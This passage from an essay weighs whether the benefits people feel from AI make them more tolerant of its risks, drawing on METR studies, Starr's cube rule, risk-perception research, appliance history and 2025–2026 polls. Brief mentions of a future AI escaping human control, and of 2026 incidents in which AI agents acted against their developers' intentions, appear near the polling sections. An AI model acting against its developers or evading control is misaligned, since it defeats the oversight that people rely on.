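There is little direct evidence that promises spoil people's enjoyment of a technology, and METR's trial suggests that they can do the opposite. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but it had slowed them down. Their expectations may have influenced their later estimates. Advertising might likewise make people feel that a technology has saved them time when it hasn't.

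A high promise probably makes a technology seem more useful than it is when people can't easily check the promise, and disappoints them when they can. A developer can't see how long her task would have taken without AI, but a housewife who had been promised time to rest and read could tell whether she had it. People can also check Musk's promise that everyone can have whatever they want, because they know what they can't afford.

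### Satisfaction at work

Most of the evidence so far concerns time and general happiness. Suh and Oh asked Korean workers more directly how generative AI had changed their satisfaction at work, on a scale from −5 to 5. Among 1,835 users, each 1% of working time saved was associated with a score 0.039 points higher, and each 1% increase in output with a score only 0.007 points higher.

The average time saving of 3.8% corresponds to about 0.15 points on this scale. Someone who saved 20% would gain almost 0.8 points. Workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied even when their output hadn't changed, as we would expect if they valued an easier day. An employer who looked only at output would miss this benefit.

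The same people estimated both the time they had saved and the change in their satisfaction, so enthusiasts may have exaggerated both. METR's trial shows how wrong people can be about the time they save. The size of the link between time saved and satisfaction is therefore uncertain, although the link remained after Suh and Oh allowed for age, education, income and type of work.

Which tasks AI takes over may matter as much as how many hours it saves. Suh and Oh asked whether each task gave workers a sense of achievement, and calculated how AI had changed the share of time workers spent on tasks that did. They assume workers care about this share as well as pay and leisure. A teacher may have more time for her pupils if AI drafts the routine letters, but she may enjoy the job less if it designs the lessons, even if she finishes earlier.

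Researchers found that the share of fulfilling work rose in some occupations and fell in others. Relatively few workers were clearly better off in both time and tasks. AI had improved some people's jobs and made others' less rewarding, but averaging the two groups would make it look as if AI had hardly changed the experience of work.

Promises of abundance leave out the benefit people get from work they are proud of. Stevenson finds that income is much more closely related to life satisfaction than to a sense of purpose. In a survey of 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose, though differences in religious belief explain this pattern. In 2024, the Japanese government began asking people about *ikigai*, the feeling that one's life is worth living. People with higher incomes reported somewhat more of it, but volunteering and taking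 part in the community mattered much more. AI could therefore make people richer without giving them the kind of benefit they get from such work.

### The large gains that averages hide

A small average benefit can conceal a large one for some people. Suh and Oh call the small group who cut their working time by more than 20% "super-savers". If 15% of users saved a quarter of their time and everyone else saved nothing, the average saving would be about 3.8%, the figure Suh and Oh found. Most users would then see little reason for the enthusiasm about AI, while the rest would find it hard to imagine working without it.

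In METR's survey, respondents who used AI more, or had more experience with it, also reported larger gains in the value of their work. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salaries and some respondents offered more than their whole estimated wage. Employees also don't receive all the value of what they produce, so their answers may not match the value of AI to their employers.

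*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for similar differences in measured task times. The average speed-up was 6%. It was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. The 12% is the more reliable sign of real differences because developers made their forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI, whereas the best result among 57 developers will usually look exceptional partly by luck.

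The most extreme claims have held up less well. Seven people in METR's survey said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It believed that another had agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

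Heavy users' gains are the hardest to measure in an experiment, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to work without AI. METR suggests asking workers how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI, then taking it away from some of them for a month.

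## How felt benefits affect tolerance of AI risk

Some of METR's developers turned down $50 an hour rather than work without AI, while half of American users would give it up for a month for about $11. These two groups might be expected to differ in how much danger from AI they would put up with. A simple argument makes that link:

1. People accept more risk from a technology that benefits them.
2. Most people feel little benefit from AI.
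3. Therefore most people tolerate little risk from AI, and they will tolerate more once they feel more benefit.

The conclusion describes the public today and makes a prediction. The description could be correct for other reasons, such as people's fear of losing their jobs, but the prediction holds only if feeling more benefit causes people to accept more risk.

### Starr's cube rule

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. He reasoned that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its costs by trial, error and correction. If so, the death rates that people have lived with for years show how much risk they are willing to accept.

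Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the three patterns that Starr saw in American data. The public seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. The death rate from disease seemed to serve as a yardstick for other risks. And the acceptable risk seemed to grow roughly with the third power of the benefit, "real or imagined". The last pattern can be written as

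R = kB³

where R is the risk of death that people accept, B is the yearly benefit per person in dollars, and k is a constant about 1,000 times larger for voluntary activities than for involuntary ones.

The typical American user values AI at about $138 a year. If AI became twice as valuable to her, the formula predicts that she would accept eight times (2³) as much risk from it. The formula also predicts that she would accept only a thousandth as much risk if it were involuntary. To offset that difference, the benefit would have to be ten times as large, or $1,380 a year, because 10³ is 1,000.

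Starr's cube rule is much less solid than it looks, so it gives only weak support to the hope that better products will calm the public. Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's data and got an exponent of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. With these exponents, doubling the benefit would multiply the tolerated risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones.

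| Exponent | Accepted risk if the benefit doubles | Accepted risk if the benefit rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (refitted, voluntary) | 3.5 times | 63 times |
| 3 (Starr) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 6 (refitted, involuntary) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

The exponent of 6 for involuntary risks rests on three points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Many drivers would not consider driving an involuntary risk. Starr had a fourth point for natural hazards, but he placed it arbitrarily because hazards have no benefit. Otway and Cohen themselves said that so few points do not justify a fitted curve.

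Starr had also relied on miners' wages, and the accident rate appeared to rise with roughly the cube of the wage. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work and would be due even if the mine were safe. If one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another, twice as dangerous, pays $3.00, total pay is only 20% higher for double the risk, which implies that risk rises with almost the fourth power of pay. But if $2.00 of each wage is basic pay, the extra for danger is 50 cents in one mine and $1.00 in the other, so it doubles along with the risk. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour from the real wages, the relationship became essentially a straight line.

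The measure of benefit matters even more for electricity. Starr valued it at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the industry's own output instead would give only about $100. Under the cube rule, this choice alone changes the predicted acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which equals Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Estimates of AI's value have the same weakness. The mean value per user is almost eleven times the median, so the cube rule would predict that a user with the mean value accepts about 1,300 times as much risk as one with the median value.

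Starr attached caveats to these results, and Otway and Cohen mainly objected that other people had begun to treat the results as laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen did think that the benefits people perceive are related to the risks they accept. Accident records can't show this relationship because they count deaths but don't record how dangerous or useful the activity seemed at the time.

### Living with a risk and accepting it

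In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The members then said how much risk would be acceptable for each.

The respondents thought that many existing risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. The benefits they saw in an activity had little relation to how risky they thought it was, but they would accept more risk from a more beneficial one. They still wanted many useful technologies to be safer than they were.

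This supports a modest version of the claim that people accept more risk from technologies that benefit them. It also means wide use of a technology is poor evidence that people consent to its risks. More than 60% of working-age Americans used generative AI by mid-2026, but an unknown number of them may think it is too dangerous.

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared the League's judgments with those of students, members of a business and professional club, and experts. All three lay groups considered home appliances, vaccinations, power mowers and football relatively safe. League members and students ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of the 30 items, while club members ranked it eighth.

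Experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. Lay people's ratings followed it only moderately, because lay people also considered how bad a disaster could be. Asked how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents said more than 10,000, and over a quarter said 100,000 or more. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in the coming year. Respondents also described the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and dreaded.

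AI resembles both household appliances and nuclear power. A chatbot that drafts letters is familiar, and its user can stop using it at any time. A future AI system that escapes human control would pose an unfamiliar, involuntary and potentially catastrophic risk. The benefits people feel come from chatbots, but the largest risks come from more powerful systems, so weighing AI's benefits against its risks involves two rather different products, even if the same company makes both.

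### Liking a technology makes it seem safer

If felt benefits make people more tolerant of AI risk, they could do so in at least two ways. A person might weigh the benefit against the danger and decide that the danger is worth it. Or she might come to like the technology and therefore think it less dangerous, in which case she would not knowingly accept more risk.

In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people rely on a general good or bad feeling instead of judging risks and benefits separately. In reality, riskier activities probably have greater benefits, if anything, because very dangerous activities that are of little use tend to be banned.

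*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In the first, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, cigarettes and microwave ovens. About half had just over five seconds for each rating. If people rely more on their feelings when they have little time to think, the hurried students should have linked low risk with high benefit more strongly. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for those with no time limit, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

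The second experiment is more relevant to AI because the researchers changed people's beliefs. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student then read short passages that described either the risks or the benefits of these technologies as high or low, and rated the technologies again. A passage about the benefits of nuclear power, for instance, described a nearly unlimited supply of electricity without imported oil and did not mention safety.

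Passages about a technology's risks often changed students' ratings of its benefits, and vice versa. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Descriptions of high benefits lowered the perceived risk of all three technologies on average. Finucane and colleagues assigned the passages at random, so this is evidence that the passages caused the changes.

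But both judgments changed as predicted in fewer than a quarter of the 657 trials. The passage changed the judgment it was meant to change in half of the trials. In 45% of that half, the other judgment also moved as predicted, while in 23% it moved the opposite way and in the rest it didn't move. Telling students that nuclear power or food preservatives had low benefits also didn't raise the perceived risk on average. If AI is similar, feeling little benefit from it may not be what makes people think it dangerous, even if a greater benefit would reassure some of them.

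Participants in the experiment gave their ratings a few minutes after reading, and they were not asked how much risk they found acceptable. Someone who thinks AI is safer because her chatbot is useful has learned nothing about its safety, so her opinion may be easy to change. A serious accident could change her mind about the risk even if the chatbot remained just as useful.

### Wringers, refrigerators and microwave ovens

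Household appliances also injured and killed people, so their history is a rough test of whether felt benefits made the public tolerant of the risk. Early electric washing machines had powered rollers that squeezed water out of clothes. The rollers could also pull in a hand or an arm, causing an injury doctors called "wringer arm". The mothers who used the machines benefited from them and had at least partly chosen them, but many of the patients were small children, who had no part in that choice.

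Families kept their washing machines. Manufacturers added safety releases that forced the rollers apart, and the danger largely disappeared when automatic washers that spun clothes dry replaced wringers. People seem to have lived with a known hazard for the sake of a machine they valued, which is roughly what the argument about AI would predict. This also fits what Fischhoff and his colleagues found, because people can keep using a machine and still want it to be safer.

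Kane's respondents valued a refrigerator twice as highly as a washing machine. Older refrigerators had a latch that opened only from the outside, and children who climbed into discarded ones while playing could suffocate. The children who died had often never lived with the refrigerator that trapped them, and its former owner no longer benefited from it.

In 1956 Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act, which required new household refrigerators to have doors that could be opened from the inside, and manufacturers replaced latches with magnetic seals. By then most American families had a refrigerator and would hardly have wanted to go without one, yet lawmakers still regulated it. Owners gave up very little, because the law removed the danger of being trapped inside and left them with the refrigerator. A theory based only on the size of a product's benefit would leave out whether the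 danger can be removed without losing that benefit.

The United States regulated microwave ovens before most people had felt any benefit from them. Congress passed the Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act in 1968, and from 1971 federal rules limited how much radiation a new oven could leak. In 1973 Consumer Reports still declined to recommend any of the ovens it had tested because they all leaked a little. By the 1990s most American homes had a microwave oven, and fear of radiation leaks had largely faded.

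People may have stopped worrying about microwave ovens because they got used to hot food in two minutes, or because the ovens met a safety standard and years passed without the feared injuries. In Finucane and colleagues' Australian sample, students' ratings of the microwave's benefits were only weakly related to their ratings of its risks, which is slight evidence against the first explanation. If safety rules helped people relax, regulation was one reason microwaves spread, and an AI company might gain public tolerance sooner from credible rules than from a more useful product.

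None of these appliances threatened people on the scale that some fear from AI, so they are better evidence about tolerance of ordinary harms, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, than about tolerance of catastrophic risk.

### What Americans say about AI

The premise that most people feel little benefit from AI is partly true. The median user would give it up for a fairly small sum, and about half of all adults didn't use chatbots in early 2026, so their benefit, if any, was indirect. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, only 24% expected AI to benefit them personally, while 43% expected it to harm them. But the question was about the future, and people who expect harm may still feel some benefit now. A minority of users also value AI very highly, so the felt benefit varies widely from person to person.

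Polls also show that Americans are worried about AI. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, 50% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew also found that 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

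The most recent evidence comes from a poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by a research centre that The Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right.

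About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But most thought growing the economy was highly important, so they did care about material gains.

The description of a wary public is therefore accurate, but none of these questions measures risk tolerance directly. Measuring it would require asking people whether they would accept a particular probability of a particular harm in exchange for a particular benefit. Someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe but expects it to take her job would also say that it is developing too fast. So would someone who accepts a high level of risk but thinks the present level is even higher.

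Political differences suggest that felt benefit is not the main influence on these answers. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. AI is unlikely to have been that much more useful to Republicans. Respondents' views of the president, who opposes a slowdown, seem more likely to explain the gap. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about keeping AI under human control.

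### Users and non-users

If feeling a benefit makes people more tolerant of AI risk, users should worry less than non-users, but even a large gap between the two groups could have other causes. In an invented country, 60% of people use AI. Half of the users and 85% of the non-users think it is developing too fast, which gives 64% overall, the same as in the American poll. The 35-point gap could arise because using AI reassures people, or because worried people refuse to use it, in which case a better chatbot would not change their minds. Younger people may also be both keener on AI and less anxious about it, which would produce a gap even if neither use nor worry affected the other.

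Comparisons of households with and without appliances had the same weakness. In a better study of AI, researchers would give a randomly chosen group free access to a good assistant for several months, with help using it, and leave another group without one. They would then ask both groups how likely they thought various harms were and how much risk they would accept. From the answers, the researchers could tell whether users had become more willing to take a risk or only thought the risk was smaller.

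Without such a study, the trend over time gives a hint. Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023 and 50% two years later. During those years generative AI went from a novelty to something that about half of working-age adults used. Greater use could have reassured people while bad news alarmed them, and the two effects might have cancelled out. Still, anyone who expects ordinary use to make the public relaxed about AI has to explain why concern barely changed as use grew so much.

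Many AI users must want strict control of it, even though there are no separate results for them. If half of adults use chatbots and 80% give high importance to keeping AI under human control, at least 30% of adults must belong to both groups, because the two shares add up to 130%. That is three in five users, and it assumes that every non-user wants human control, the assumption most favourable to the idea that using AI makes people relaxed about it. By the same reasoning, at least 28% of users think AI is developing too fast. The true shares are probably much higher. The minimums are approximate because Pew measured use in February and AP-NORC asked about policy in September, but any growth in use between the surveys would raise them.

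These users are not being inconsistent. A family can depend on its refrigerator and want a law about the door.

### Risks that other people impose

A user chooses to ask a chatbot about a rash and bears most of the harm if the answer is wrong, but she doesn't choose whether a company builds a system it may be unable to control. If such a system caused a catastrophe, it would harm people who had never used a chatbot, and quitting chatbots would not protect her. Starr's factor of 1,000 for involuntary risks is unreliable, but Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important to whether people accept it. Making chatbots more useful would not give people control over the risk of a catastrophe or a way to avoid it.

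Job losses pose a different problem for the argument because the danger grows with the benefit. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running day and night along Interstate 35. As such trucks improve, shops and their customers gain more, and Theusch loses his job sooner. A laundress in the 1920s could have had the same worry about the washing machine. Seeing the machine work well would not have made either worker more tolerant of the risk.

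People may also doubt that anyone will manage the risk competently. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI. On AI, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher from Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that companies were free to "do whatever they want". Someone who holds this view might accept the same technology under a regulator she trusted, so her tolerance would depend more on the regulator than on what AI did for her.

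The idea that people tolerate more risk from AI when they benefit from it does not easily explain the views of some AI company leaders. Few people gain more from AI than these leaders, yet Ortutay and Sanders report that some of them have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Their motives may be mixed, since a rule that slows every company can help the one that is ahead, but they also know more than most people about what the systems can do.

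Events in 2026 may also have affected people's tolerance of AI risk. Ortutay and Sanders write that the possibility of powerful AI evading human control, once confined to science fiction, had become a more pressing concern. AI agents acted against their developers' intentions in several widely reported incidents that year. A single poll can't show whether these incidents changed people's minds, but a survey that asked the same people the same questions before and after an incident could. Researchers might find that one alarming report affects people's views more than months of useful help with spreadsheets.

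### Is low tolerance a mistake?

A simple calculation suggests that wariness can be reasonable for someone who gets little from AI. If V is the value placed on preventing one death and B is a person's yearly benefit, the largest yearly risk of death worth accepting for that benefit is

p = B/V

American regulators set V, the value of a statistical life, at about $10 million. The median user's yearly benefit, B, is $138, so the acceptable risk of death for that user is about 1 in 72,000 a year. For someone with the mean benefit of $1,494, it is about 1 in 6,700. A person who believes that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her this year should count that risk as a cost of $10,000, which is more than any chatbot she currently uses is worth to her. For someone who doesn't use AI or benefit from it indirectly, the acceptable risk is zero.

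In this formula, doubling the benefit doubles the acceptable risk, while Starr's cube rule would multiply it by eight. So even if people weigh benefits and risks quite sensibly, a chatbot twice as useful should make them only slightly more willing to risk a catastrophe. Increasing the benefit from $138 to $276 a year raises the acceptable risk from 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 36,000.

Nobody has accident statistics from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and people handle small probabilities badly even when good figures exist. *Risk Within Reason*, by Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, notes that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000. With V at $10 million, the first risk costs $1 a year and the second costs $100, which is most of what AI is worth to the median user. Her intuition is therefore of little help in judging whether a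 risk in this range is negligible or cancels most of the benefit.

Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses Zeckhauser and Viscusi's broader charge that society manages risks to life badly. They argue that officials may overreact to unlikely but striking dangers, such as a nuclear accident, and do too little about the voluntary risks that people take every day. A critic of AI regulation could similarly argue that if voters' fear of an unlikely disaster delays useful systems, some people will be worse off and few of them will know it.

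Slowing AI down could cause large losses. AI helped to find more cancers in the Swedish mammography trial, but if a radiologist misses a woman's tumour, she has no reason to blame the delay of a computer program. AI systems that speed up medical research could bring far larger benefits. The $138 figure leaves out treatments that don't exist yet, so it may greatly understate what the public would lose. President Trump gives a different reason for not slowing down, saying that China would gain an advantage.

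Both views can be right about different systems. A program that reads mammograms poses almost no risk of escaping human control, so there is little reason to delay it on those grounds. The decision is harder for the most powerful general systems, because the abilities that might lead to new medicines might also make the systems hard to control.

The refrigerator law avoided that difficulty because engineers could change the door without changing the rest of the machine. No one has an equally simple way to keep a very capable AI system under control. Until someone finds one, a strict rule may have to delay some of the benefits along with the danger, and people who feel few of those benefits today have less reason to object.
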